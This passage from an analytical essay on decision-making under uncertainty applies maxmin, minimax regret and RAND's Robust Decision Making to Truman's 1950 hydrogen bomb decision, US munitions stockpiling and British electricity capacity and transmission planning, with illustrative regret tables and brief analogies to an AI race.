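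This was a serious objection, because atomic bombs can't deter anyone if they don't survive the first attack. But the danger was some years off. In June 1950 America had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb only ten months earlier, and its bombers could reach the United States only on one-way missions. The Soviets would have needed a large atomic arsenal as well as Supers to carry out the attack McMahon feared.

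The two sides also disagreed about which choice would be easier to undo. Commissioner Henry Smyth, a physicist, thought a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Strauss replied in effect that reversing a public renunciation during a crisis might look like a declaration of hostile intent. He also doubted that the Kremlin would believe the renunciation.

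Truman appointed a committee of three to advise him: Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Acheson couldn't see how America could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On January 31, 1950, the three recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly. McGeorge Bundy (1982), in *The New York Review of Books*, describes a seven-minute meeting at which Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. Everyone nodded, and Truman replied that in that case "we have no choice". (The account comes from an aide to Acheson, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterward.)

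The recommendation covered work only as far as a test, at an estimated cost of $100–200 million. Acheson had wanted it to explicitly reserve the decision on production, but he dropped that clause when Johnson objected. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategic review that Truman ordered the same day, quotes the committee of three's report as warning that deciding to find out whether the bomb worked might prejudge the later decisions. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

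### A table of the choice

None of the participants drew up a table like the one below, and its utilities are illustrative. The three states are possible Soviet policies, since the Soviet Union could respond to what America did. Each state corresponds to a view held at the time. The Joint Chiefs expected the Soviet Union to build the bomb regardless, Fermi and Rabi thought a mutual pledge not to build it might work, and the majority of the advisers hoped that America's example would be enough.

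In the table, a world where neither side has the Super is worth 10 to the United States, and one where both have it is worth 4. Where two numbers appear, the first follows the committee's view that atomic bombs would limit the harm of a Soviet lead, and the second follows McMahon's view that such a lead would be a catastrophe. Fermi and Rabi didn't say what should happen if another country broke the pledge, so the table assumes that the United States would then build the Super, starting late.

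| Option | Soviet Union builds regardless | Holds back only under a mutual pledge | Holds back if America does | Largest regret, committee's view | Largest regret, McMahon's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Renounce unconditionally | 2 or −100 | 2 or −100 | 10 | 8 | 110 |
| Pledge, and build if a rival tests | 3 or −100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 104 |

Both rules favor building under McMahon's numbers. Under the committee's numbers, maxmin still favors building, because even a slight disadvantage is worse than parity, but minimax regret favors the pledge. The committee's claim about the atomic arsenal could therefore persuade someone who wanted to minimize regret, but not someone who looked only at the worst outcome.

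Minimax regret favors the pledge over building as long as a Soviet lead would leave America less than 6 units worse off than parity, where 6 is the amount America would gain if both sides did without the bomb. If the pledge is not available, the same test decides between building and renouncing. On the committee's numbers, the largest regret is then 2 for renouncing and 6 for building. Adding the pledge raises the largest regret for renouncing to 8, because a country that simply renounces the bomb gives up the chance of a bargain. This is another case of menu dependence, though here the rule picks the new option.

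The table leaves out the possibility that the Super couldn't be made to work. In that case, trying to build it would have wasted some money and some atomic bombs, a regret too small to affect the result. The table also leaves out the majority's moral objection. If building a weapon of genocide is so wrong that its utility falls from 4 to 1 in every state, then on the committee's numbers renouncing it is better whatever the Soviet Union does, and no rule for uncertain choices is needed. On McMahon's numbers, both rules still favor building.

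Truman, however, never seriously considered the pledge. Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argues that it amounted to a ban on thermonuclear tests and needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and the staff of the committee of three didn't study the idea. McMahon did consider a pledge but dismissed it as worthless. He had been told that monitoring instruments might not register the fusion products, and he saw little use in detecting a Soviet test if America was by then too far behind to catch up. His second point matters more for the table, because the pledge is worth 3 in the first column only if America could recover quickly from a late start.

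### York's alternative histories

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York (1975) tried to work out how long the recovery would have taken, starting from the actual tests. On November 1, 1952, the United States exploded Mike, a device with a yield of 10 megatons (equivalent to 10 million tons of TNT). It was the first test of a design by Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in which a small atomic explosion ignites a fusion explosion of any size. York uses "superbomb" only for weapons of this kind. Later that month, the United States tested King, a very large atomic bomb with a yield of 500 kilotons (half a megaton).

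The first Soviet test to involve fusion, which American intelligence called Joe 4, followed on August 12, 1953. It yielded a few hundred kilotons, and York thinks it was probably smaller than King. The Soviet Union didn't explode a true superbomb, of a few megatons, until November 1955. By then the United States had tested six more, including Bravo in March 1954, which yielded 15 megatons and was easy to adapt for aircraft.

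York then imagines that America renounces the Super in January 1950 but improves its atomic bombs as the committee advised, and that the Soviet Union ignores the gesture. King is ready by November 1952 at the latest, so when Joe 4 explodes, the Soviet Union has only caught up. The explosion alarms Washington, which starts a crash program. If that program takes as long as the real one, it produces a superbomb in April 1956. York thinks it could have finished sooner, perhaps by September 1955, because computers had improved greatly since 1950 and boosting experiments would have yielded useful data.

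His two alternative histories differ only in the date of the Soviet superbomb. In the "worst plausible" one, the date is the same as in reality. In the "most probable" one, it is later, because without the Mike test Soviet scientists don't know that a much better design exists and have no fallout from the test to analyze.

| History | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb | America's position |
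|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years ahead |
| Most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 | Roughly 1 to 3 years ahead |
| Worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 | Between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind |

(York at one point dates the Soviet superbomb to August 1955, which must be a slip, since he also says that his two American dates fall on either side of it. Strauss (1955), by then chairman of the commission, wrote to President Eisenhower on November 23 that news of a test of 1 to 5 megatons had arrived the day before.)

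York argues that America would have been safe even if it had been five months behind. Turning a successful test into a large stock of weapons takes much longer than that, and America had more production capacity. In the meantime, it would have had King and a large stock of ordinary atomic bombs. If York is right, the committee's 3 is a much better estimate than McMahon's −100.

York also thought restraint might have brought a large gain by delaying the superbomb until the time of Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin. He put the chance of success at much less than even but thought the possible gain worth a small risk. His argument relies on probabilities, and the table shows how much it depends on the size of the loss. On the committee's numbers, pledging has a higher expected utility than building if the chance that the Soviet Union would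 keep a pledge is above about 14 percent. On McMahon's numbers, that chance must be above about 95 percent.

The most doubtful step in York's reconstruction is his assumption that an American program begun in 1953 would have reached something like the Teller-Ulam idea just as quickly. Teller and Ulam had the idea in 1951, during the final calculations for a fusion experiment that America had planned in response to the first Soviet bomb. Better computers and more data make York's assumption reasonable, but no one can predict when an invention will come. If the idea had taken two years longer, the Soviet lead in the worst plausible case would have been almost two and a half years. York also had a broader thesis to defend. In the preface to his book on the subject, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), he argues that American policy made the arms race run substantially faster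 than national security required.

### Would Stalin have held back?

Little evidence supports the hope that America's example would restrain the Soviet Union. Bundy finds no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated, and notes that Oppenheimer and Conant never gave solid reasons for expecting them to. Soviet scientists knew the weapon was possible from their own work, from American public statements and from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) traces the high-priority Soviet effort to the successful Soviet atomic test in August 1949, five months before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, whose ideas were central to the first Soviet hydrogen bombs, dismissed the committee's hopes in his memoirs.

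The Soviet program also aimed to do more than match America's largest atomic bomb. In 1950 the council overseeing the designs concluded that a powerful atomic bomb could not replace the two hydrogen bombs under development, partly because those would show that people could harness the energy of light elements. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, put the yield of one of the two, Joe 4, at almost half a megaton, about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb, and stress that an aircraft could drop it. Mike, which used liquid deuterium as fuel, was an experimental device, not a practical weapon.

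This evidence does not rule out a Soviet response to American policy. In February 1950, within weeks of Truman's public announcement, the Soviet government issued the resolutions that set its program's course. The announcement could have sped up a program that was already under way. Even if it did, nothing in the record suggests that Stalin would have agreed to stop.

Both of York's alternative histories assume that the Soviet Union ignores American restraint, so evidence that Stalin would have gone ahead anyway doesn't count against York's estimate of the danger. It does weaken the case for expecting restraint to bring a benefit. If the Soviet Union would certainly have built the bomb whatever America did, only the first column of the table applies, and building is better than either kind of restraint, though by only 1 or 2 units on the committee's numbers. The remaining argument for restraint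 is York's chance of a delay long enough for Stalin's successors to negotiate. Stalin died in March 1953, before either country had a superbomb that an aircraft could carry.

### How long a lead, and what else protected the country

How much the United States stood to regret not building the hydrogen bomb in 1950 depended on how long a Soviet lead would last and what the United States could do in the meantime. It had hundreds of atomic bombs, so a Soviet lead of five months would have given it little reason for regret, though the same lead could be fatal to a country with no other defense. A lead of several years might have let the Soviet Union build the arsenal McMahon feared. Anyone who cites 1950 in support of a Manhattan Project for AI would need evidence about how long a rival's lead would last and what the country behind could do during it.

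York had the advantage of knowing when the Soviet tests took place. In January 1950, informed people took seriously the possibility of a Soviet superbomb within two years, and minimax regret gives full weight to every possibility on the planner's list. A planner could leave this one out only with good intelligence, which America lacked. The American atomic arsenal was a better reason for calm because it didn't depend on when the Soviets would build a superbomb.

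Bundy calls York's case "persuasive technically, but not politically". He thinks a president who had renounced the Super would have suffered very heavy political damage if the Soviet Union then appeared to make a breakthrough, even if the country was in no danger. For a president who counts that damage, the regret from restraint is much larger than it is for the country. Public opinion was more mixed than Bundy's concern might imply, though. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 percent supported the decision and 18 percent opposed it, but about half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

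Strauss believed that Truman had acted just in time, since the first Soviet fusion test came less than a year after Mike. York's dates make that unlikely, but they don't show that Truman used the wrong rule. With McMahon's numbers, maxmin and minimax regret both favor building, and so does expected utility unless a Soviet promise was almost certain to hold. We therefore can't tell from Truman's choice which rule he was closest to following. Nor can we use later events to show that any of the rules was right, because they show only how one option turned out in one state of the world. The disagreement that mattered in 1950 was over how much harm a temporary Soviet lead would do.

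Few of the people involved could estimate it. George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, never knew how many atomic bombs America had or could make, or how powerful they were, and never asked. The Pentagon's liaison to the Atomic Energy Commission admitted in November that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about what the Super would add to the existing arsenal. Truman approved the program without reading the supporting analysis.

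## Regret in American munitions planning

By the early 1980s military analysts had computer models of combat but disagreed about what the models were good for. When Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force sailed to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had. At the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the American military, skeptics challenged the models' supporters to predict the outcome. The supporters declined, saying that the models were for insight.

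Robust Decision Making (RDM) grew out of such arguments at RAND. RDM analysts run a model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions to see how each option does, instead of using the model to make a forecast. Each set of assumptions is a "future", or a state in the terms used so far. The analysts look for a robust option, one that performs well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures, and they often use regret to make the comparison.

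*Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper 2022) recommends this approach to the American national security agencies. Popper calculates regret as Savage did, but RDM analysts usually don't then pick the option with the smallest maximum regret.

### What to put in the stockpile

An air force has to buy its bombs and missiles years before it knows which war it will fight. Guided bombs are fairly cheap, but an aircraft has to fly close to the target to drop them. Long-range missiles keep the aircraft out of danger but cost far more, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them. Loeb (2005), in a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, criticized the Pentagon for predicting its needs from a few specific war scenarios and for leaving cost out of the core of the analysis. Loeb found that even for a single war, the best stockpile changes with the budget, factory capacity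 and the time available to prepare.

The list of scenarios was short partly because of internal politics. Popper describes how the armed services and defense offices negotiated an official set with great effort and were then reluctant to change it, because any new scenario might make some service's favorite program look bad.

*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies robust decision making (RDM) to the mix of munitions that aircraft carry. RDM starts by sorting the problem into four lists: uncertainties outside the planners' control, actions they can take, models linking actions to results, and measures of success. Here the uncertainties included future threats and funding. The planners could choose which weapons to stock and how to replace the ones they used. A fast computer model assigned the available weapons to targets.

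The analysts put that model inside a program that generated many thousands of possible histories, each a twenty-year series of military campaigns. They started with a broad range of mixes, moved on to some that looked more robust, and tested these against the simulated histories. They then searched for the conditions that exposed each strategy's weaknesses. Lempert and colleagues followed one strategy, "Big+Deter-Mixed", through a moderate and an extreme scenario.

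Lempert and colleagues report that one of the strategies was robust over a wide range of futures. Its success depended on both the planners' target mix of weapons and the rules for restocking after each campaign. Restocking matters because the model covers twenty years instead of one war. An air force's stockpile at the start of a second war depends on what it used in the first and what it has bought since, which a comparison of stockpiles for a single war would miss.

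The study was a proof of concept that analysts can examine a real procurement question across thousands of possible futures and learn something they would otherwise have missed. It does not show that the Pentagon bought better weapons as a result.

### Three rules, three stockpiles

An example with invented numbers shows how regret can work in such a study. Suppose three stockpiles cost the same, and analysts have simulated how each would perform in 1,000 futures. A stockpile's score is the percentage of targets it destroys on time. To keep the table short, the futures fall into four groups, and a stockpile's score is the same in every future within a group.

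| Stockpile | Weak air defenses (600 futures) | Strong air defenses (380) | Two wars close together (15) | Air bases destroyed at the start (5) | Worst score | Largest regret | Futures with regret of 10 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly bombs | 95 | 45 | 20 | 6 | 6 | 40 | 605 |
| Balanced | 90 | 77 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 985 |
| Mostly missiles | 70 | 85 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 400 |

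Maxmin selects mostly bombs because they gain one percentage point in five futures where the air force has practically lost anyway. That point doesn't affect the choice under minimax regret, which selects mostly missiles because the balanced stockpile runs out of missiles when one war follows another and falls 35 points short of the best stockpile. This happens in only 15 futures, while the missile-heavy stockpile falls 25 points short in the 600 futures with weak air defenses.

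RDM analysts would more likely set a regret threshold, say 10 points, and ask which stockpile stays within it in the most futures. The balanced stockpile does so in 985 out of 1,000. Its regret of 35 in the other 15 counts as a failure but doesn't decide the choice by itself.

The threshold rule makes the same choice as minimax regret when the threshold is just high enough for some stockpile to pass in every future. Here that threshold is 25 points, where the mostly-missile stockpile passes in all 1,000 futures. As the threshold falls toward zero, the rule picks the stockpile that is best most often, which is the mostly-bomb one. The balanced stockpile wins at any threshold from 8 up to just below 25. An analyst who reports only the result at 10 hides a judgment about how large a shortfall matters, and the decision maker ought to see how the choice changes with the threshold.

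Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The bomb-heavy stockpile has zero regret when the air bases are destroyed, but hits only 6 percent of its targets. Popper warns that every available option may be disagreeable even if one of them has no regret, so RDM studies often include absolute goals, such as a minimum percentage of targets hit, alongside regret.

### Finding the weak spot and fixing it

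It is easy to see in the table where the balanced stockpile fails, but a real study has dozens of uncertain inputs and thousands of runs, so analysts use an algorithm to look for a pattern, commonly the Patient Rule Induction Method. It starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims off a thin slice, such as those with the longest gaps between wars. Each time, it picks the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures. The result is a short description of where the stockpile fails, perhaps "a second major war within three years and slow missile production". A good description covers most of the failures and few of the successes.

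Popper calls such a description a scenario. Analysts usually write scenarios before modeling, but here the scenario comes from the results, so it describes the conditions that matter for this option.

Planners can then try to repair the option. Suppose they keep the balanced stockpile but adopt a rule that replaces missiles before anything else after a war. The rule slightly lowers the scores in most futures, to 88 against weak defenses and 75 against strong ones. It raises the score for two wars close together from 25 to 50, and the score if the air bases are destroyed stays at 5. The largest regret is now 10, so the repaired stockpile passes the threshold in all 1,000 futures, and it is also the minimax regret choice. Savage's rule selects from a fixed set of options, so much of the practical value of RDM probably comes from using the regrets to work out which options to add.

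An early RDM study of climate policy followed the same steps on a larger scale. It compared four strategies (carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together, and neither) in 1,611 futures, which differed in 30 uncertain inputs. Taxes alone and the combination beat the other two. Of these, the combination had lower and less variable regret, except where climate damage was small or new technology spread easily without help. The analysts then had a computer search the inputs they had not examined for a plausible future that would overturn the result, and it found none. The combination was the best choice under both minimax regret and a threshold-style test.

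### Putting the odds in last

Analysts in an RDM study use probabilities only at the end, when they compare the remaining options. They ask what someone would have to believe about the odds to prefer one option to another.

In the munitions example, the stockpile with the lowest average regret depends on the chance of two wars close together, assuming the other groups keep their original proportions. The plain balanced stockpile has lower average regret than mostly missiles if that chance is below about 21 percent. Adding the restocking rule raises this threshold to about 42 percent, but if the chance is below about 7 percent, the balanced stockpile does better on average without the rule. An official who is unsure whether the chance is 10 or 30 percent can therefore choose the restocking rule without settling the question.

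At any given odds, the option with the lowest average regret also has the highest expected utility, because the best possible score in each future is the same whichever option the planner picks. This step therefore repeats an ordinary expected-utility comparison for every possible value of a disputed probability. Expressing the results as regret makes the gaps between options easier to read.

Popper illustrates the comparison with a chart adapted from a study of Israel's natural gas supply. It shows how four courses of action perform as the odds of a stressful scenario rise from 1 in 100 to 100 to 1. One course does well when stress is unlikely and another when it is likely. A third is seldom the best but is second best at most odds, and Popper suggests it as a hedge. Someone who considered only two or three scenarios, or who picked the best option at a single estimate of the odds, would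 probably have discarded it.

*Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019), RAND's advice to the Air Force, likewise favors trade-off curves over a single recommended answer. The curves leave room for judgment but don't give planners a rule for choosing, so two officials who agree on every number can still choose differently.

### Why not just plan for the worst?

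The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, criticize worst-case planning for assuming that a few cases can guide a decision. Mathematically, this approach differs from maxmin. A maxmin planner compares every option in every state, while a worst-case planner often picks one frightening scenario at the start and buys whatever suits it. If the scenario is two wars close together, the planner buys mostly missiles and gives up 25 points in the 600 futures with weak air defenses, without calculating that loss.

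In climate economics, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, a 2025 paper on models that combine the climate and the economy, likewise describes maxmin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. It calls both rules "robust decision-making", which is easily confused with RAND's method, Robust Decision Making (RDM). Applying strict minimax regret to a climate model lets one extreme combination of assumptions determine the answer, which an RDM study with a threshold can avoid.

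### Counting futures means weighting them

The analysts chose which futures to simulate, so the balanced stockpile's passing in 985 of 1,000 does not mean it has a 98.5 percent chance of success. If they add another 1,000 versions of two wars close together, the balanced stockpile still passes in only 985, while the mostly-missiles stockpile passes in 1,400 of the 2,000 and wins, even though nobody has learned anything about the likelihood of war. Under minimax regret, duplicating states does not change the ranking. A rule that counts futures prevents one extreme case from determining the choice, but only by giving each simulated future a weight.

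Analysts can make the sample less arbitrary by spreading the test cases evenly over the range of each uncertain input, as Popper recommends. This at least makes the selection easier to reproduce. But someone still chooses the inputs and their ranges, and an even spread is itself a choice to weight every part of a range equally. Popper also warns that people can manipulate a decision process by adding redundant data and model runs until other views go unheard.

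The problem would be worse in the choice between racing for advanced AI and a settlement. In the first race table, the largest regrets were 60 for settling and 40 for racing. With any regret threshold below 40, settling passes in every unwinnable future and racing passes in every winnable one, so the option that passes more often depends on which kind of future the analysts simulated more. With a threshold between 40 and 60, racing passes in every future. Thousands of simulations would help only if they revealed conditions that an official could check, or a better option.

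Simulations can also leave out the future that matters. The climate study accepted only futures in which its model reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 and new technology spread no faster than the fastest rates on record. These filters make sense for energy, but similar ones in a study of advanced AI would exclude the sudden changes that make people want to race.

If analysts measure regret against the best option they tested, adding an option to the list can change the regrets of the others, a problem called menu dependence. Popper also describes measuring regret against the strategy that would have been best for the exact conditions of each future. If a computer can find that strategy for every future, adding an option no longer changes the regrets of the others. This method takes more computation, and its results depend on how well the model represents what is possible.

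### Who can run the models, and who is on the other side

RDM needs a model that is fast enough to run thousands of times and accurate enough to trust. Participants in a workshop that Leftwich and colleagues held with the Air Force doubted that suitable models were available and accurate enough, or that the service had the staff to use them. The RAND team suggested starting with a mostly qualitative trial on one investment decision, which it thought would take 8 to 12 months. Popper, writing three years later, knew of no complete system of this kind in the American national security agencies.

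Where no formal model exists, as in much of diplomacy, Popper would ask experts to write down what they think causes what and then test their disagreements. Critics could call such a model ad hoc, but Popper replies that officials already argue from unstated models of this sort.

A more fundamental difficulty is that an intelligent enemy can respond to American plans. The National Academies point out that intelligence assessments cover what adversaries threaten and how they decide, but leave out how adversaries interact with those plans. Suppose a rival knows that the United States has the plain balanced stockpile and has just used up its missiles. The rival can choose to start the second war now, rather than drawing its next move at random from 1,000 futures, so the 15 futures in which the threshold rule allowed failure become the main concern. Failing in 15 cases out of 1,000 may be acceptable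 when the uncertainty is about weather or fuel prices, but the largest regret deserves much more attention when an enemy can pick the case.

Analysts can respond by treating the enemy's policy as an uncertain input, as the earlier tables did with a rival that either matches or always races. They can also plan for changes of course. Popper recommends deciding in advance which signals to watch for and how to respond to them, and treating any policy toward an adversary as an experiment. That works for a stockpile if the warning comes before the missiles run out and factories can make more in time. However, a rival that understands the plan has a strong incentive to hide the signals.

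## Least worst regret in British electricity planning

RAND's analysts calculate regrets but usually leave the final choice to the decision maker's judgment. In Great Britain, the electricity system operator has instead used Savage's rule, under the name "least worst regret", to decide how much generating capacity to buy and which power lines to build. National Grid did this work at first, and its successor, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), does it now.

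### Pricing a shortage and a surplus

In 2014 the government was preparing its first capacity auction, in which power station owners compete for payments to have their stations available in a later winter. National Grid had to recommend how much capacity to buy for the winter of 2018–19. The government's reliability standard allows an average of three hours a year in which the market fails to meet demand. Those hours seldom lead to blackouts, because the operator can first call on reserves or lower the voltage slightly.

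National Grid modeled 31 cases with different assumptions about the economy, renewable energy, weather, power station breakdowns and imports. Each case needed a different amount of capacity to meet the standard. Four outside experts appointed by the government to check the work suggested using least worst regret to choose one figure, and National Grid adopted the method. The Panel of Technical Experts' *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2014) describes it as "well-proven" and suited to a low appetite for risk.

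The calculation puts a price on both kinds of mistake. If the country buys too little, some demand goes unmet, and each missing megawatt-hour counts at the value of lost load, an estimate of what a power cut costs consumers. If it buys too much, each surplus megawatt counts at the cost of new entry, the yearly price of new capacity. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* gives the formula with the prices from National Grid's 2015 report. The cost of buying x megawatts in scenario i is

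C(x, i) = £17,000 × E(x, i) + £49,000 × x,

where E(x, i) is the expected number of megawatt-hours that go unserved over the winter.

One more megawatt saves one megawatt-hour in every hour of shortage. It is therefore worth buying as long as the expected hours of shortage exceed 49,000/17,000, or about 2.9. This threshold is almost exactly the government's three-hour standard, so the cheapest purchase in each scenario is roughly the amount that just meets it. The regret of any other purchase is its extra cost in that scenario.

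These government prices measure the gaps between outcomes in pounds. Nobody publishes a comparable price for losing a race for advanced AI.

### Only the extremes count

Suppose planners consider three scenarios, in which the country needs 44, 45 or 48 gigawatts (GW). Suppose also that each extra gigawatt halves the expected amount of unserved energy. If the country needs m gigawatts and buys x, the regret in millions of pounds is

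49 × [ (2^(m − x) − 1) / 0.693 + x − m ],

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

| Capacity bought (GW) | Regret if 44 needed (£m) | Regret if 45 needed (£m) | Regret if 48 needed (£m) | Largest regret (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0 | 22 | 864 | 864 |
| 45 | 14 | 0 | 348 | 348 |
| 46 | 45 | 14 | 114 | 114 |
| about 46.4 | 62 | 26 | 62 | 62 |
| 47 | 85 | 45 | 22 | 85 |
| 48 | 130 | 85 | 0 | 130 |

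Least worst regret picks about 46.4 GW, where the regrets in the lowest and highest scenarios are equal. Buying more would raise the regret in the lowest scenario, and buying less would raise it in the highest. Planners could move the middle scenario anywhere between 44 and 48 GW, or add a hundred more scenarios in that range, without changing the answer.

Changing the highest or lowest requirement changes the amount purchased. If the highest requirement were 49 GW instead of 48, the rule would select about 47.2 GW and consumers would pay about £36 million more a year. Lowering the lowest requirement from 44 GW to 43 would reduce the purchase by only about 0.3 GW. The highest requirement has more influence because unserved energy doubles with each missing gigawatt, while a surplus gigawatt never costs more than £49 million.

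A planner who thought the middle scenario 80 percent likely and the others 10 percent each would minimize expected cost by buying about 45.7 GW. Least worst regret doesn't use probabilities, but when every scenario has the same cost curve, shifted left or right, it gives the purchase that would minimize expected cost if every requirement between the two extremes were equally likely. (As the purchase rises, average regret over that range stops falling at the point where the regrets at the two ends are equal.) In the race table with two states, the rule gave the same choice as even odds. Here it gives the same choice as odds spread evenly over a range, which is set by whoever chooses the extreme scenarios.

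Real data show the same dependence. National Grid's 2015 report used five main scenarios and 14 variations on them. Anderson and Zachary found that just two of the variations determined the answer, 47.8 GW, and that the other 17 scenarios could change without affecting it as long as they didn't become more extreme. They also proved more generally that if planners choose n quantities that can vary continuously, and the cost curves are suitably shaped, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the result. A government that used minimax regret to choose a single level of spending on an AI race could therefore find that its choice depended on only two forecasts, one alarming and one reassuring.

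After Anderson and Zachary presented their analysis to National Grid, the company tested its 2017 recommendation more thoroughly, and it held up. Anderson (2022), in *Energy system planning using minimax regret*, applied a compromise rule to the 2015 data. The rule groups seven variations around each main scenario, requires each variation to be at least a tenth as likely as the main scenario but no more likely, and finds the largest expected regret for each group. The recommended purchase falls only from 47.79 to 47.65 GW, so the extreme cases had raised that year's figure only slightly compared with this milder rule.

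### Approval with reservations

In 2014 the expert panel called least worst regret the best practice where probabilities are hard to assign, but it objected strongly to treating all 31 cases as equally likely. Some cases differed only in the weather or in the flow of electricity through undersea cables. Analysts can estimate how often those vary, and the panel wanted the model to include such probabilities. It also doubted one scenario in which Britain would add 2.8 GW of wind power over three years, a third less than its recent pace.

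The panel recommended testing much lower weights for outlying cases, perhaps 5 percent of the weight on the central ones. When National Grid tried weighting the following year, it had no material effect on the recommendation. This result offers limited reassurance, because moderate weights often have no effect. In the example above, halving the weight on the regrets in both extreme scenarios leaves the answer at 46.4 GW. The middle scenario affects the answer only when the weights on the extreme scenarios fall below about 42 percent of the weight on the middle one.

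The Panel of Technical Experts' *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2015) again supported least worst regret, as the best way to take a conservative approach to risk. But the panel thought two of the inputs led National Grid to buy too much. The first was the value of lost load. National Grid priced every megawatt-hour of shortage at £17,000, as if consumers had lost power without warning, although some or all of the remedies the operator would try first would cost no more than £6,000. The panel thought pricing these remedies properly might cut the purchase by 0.9 GW or more. In the example, valuing all unserved energy at £6,000 would cut the purchase by 1.5 GW, but that value is too low for the shortages that end in disconnections.

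The second was a scenario that repeated the cold winter of 2010–11. The three-hour standard is a long-run average that already includes cold winters, so the panel argued that adding a separate scenario counted them twice. National Grid replied that nine winters without a shortage and one with 30 hours of it would meet the standard, yet consumers might find the bad winter more than ten times as harmful as three hours. The panel answered that most of the 30 hours would involve small shortfalls, often with enough warning for people to put off using electricity. They disagreed about how harm grows with the length of a shortage, which is a question about the utilities assigned to outcomes, and adding an extreme scenario is a clumsy way to answer it.

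The panel also pointed out that National Grid would take some of the blame for a blackout but would pay nothing for surplus capacity. It found no evidence that the company had exploited its position. Still, an organization with those incentives has a reason to favor pessimistic scenarios, and a single one can be enough to raise the capacity that least worst regret recommends.

### A premium on top of the rule

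In 2025 NESO began adding capacity to the amount it calculated using least worst regret. Britain buys most of its capacity four years before it is needed and tops this up a year ahead, when planners know more. For the 2026–27 top-up auction, NESO recommended 5.8 GW, including a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) supported the premium, which kept the level of caution in line with earlier government decisions. NESO added 0.4 GW again in 2026, as part of a 5.0 GW target for 2027–28.

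NESO had improved its modeling by moving some uncertainties, such as how much promised capacity would fail to appear, out of the list of scenarios and into statistical simulations around a central case. This is close to what the panel had asked for in 2014. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026) explains that the change created the need for a premium because it left fewer scenarios in the regret calculation. The extreme scenarios had accounted for much of the caution in the results, so without them NESO had to decide how cautious to be and add that amount separately.

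The panel accepts the premium but calls it ad hoc, and thinks it shows the government needs to review the three-hour standard. If the central forecasts are unbiased, recent purchases have aimed for fewer than three hours of shortage a year. The prices for shortages and new capacity are also more than ten years old. But three reviews of the capacity market have described the government's decisions as cost-effective, so buying more than the standard requires may not have been a costly mistake.

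In 2026 the panel recommended that NESO clarify how it will replace least worst regret with a fully stochastic method, based on probability distributions. It also recommended that NESO and the government set formal rules for risk premiums and quantiles. A quantile is a level that simulated results stay below in a chosen share of cases. For example, planners might prepare for a peak demand that only one simulation in ten exceeds. Major structural changes could remain as separate scenarios for stress tests. The panel reported that progress over the previous year had been slow and nobody had yet worked out how the new method would produce a recommended purchase.

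### Which power lines to build

The operator also used least worst regret in its yearly review of proposed power lines and other improvements to the transmission network. When the network can't carry all the power generators want to send, the operator pays some of them to produce less and others, on the far side of the bottleneck, to produce more. A new line reduces these payments but may be underused if demand or new power stations don't appear as expected.

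In September 2016 Ofgem, the energy regulator, asked National Grid to reconsider the method. Ofgem worried that one scenario, Gone Green, could make the rule recommend building lines too early or building lines the country would never need. National Grid replied in what is now NESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*, conceding that the two scenarios at opposite ends of the range determine the answer and that the one with the most congestion can dominate. The regret from building an unnecessary line can't exceed the line's cost, but the regret from not building a necessary one has no such limit.

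National Grid kept the rule because it trusted probabilities even less. A gas company would probably give a low-carbon future a lower probability than a wind farm developer would, even if both were honest. Changing one probability could change which line won approval, and abuse would be hard to detect. Minimax cost seemed too pessimistic, since it would mean building the network for the most expensive scenario alone.

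The review illustrates the rule with four strategies and four scenarios. The strategy it selects is best in only one scenario but never falls more than 5 units short of the best, while the other three fall short by as much as 7, 10 and 17. Maxmin would select a different strategy, whose lowest payoff is 17 rather than 15.

One of the review's arguments for the rule is weak. The review cites Loomes and Sugden's 1982 theory to show that minimizing regret is rational, but that theory is about the regret people feel, not the regret the rule calculates.

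National Grid added two safeguards. A committee, with Ofgem as an observer, would examine recommendations that were not clear-cut. Analysts would also calculate how likely each scenario would have to be to justify a recommendation, which let them consider probabilities without anyone having to agree on them in advance. RAND's analysts similarly consider probabilities at the end of a study.

National Grid also applied the rule one year at a time, deciding each year whether to continue or delay a project. Early work is cheap, so the regret from another year of it is small and the rule tends to favour continuing. Construction is expensive, so the rule becomes less likely to favour continuing as a project advances. This lets planners keep competing projects open until they know more, but it also means paying for preparatory work on lines that may never be built.

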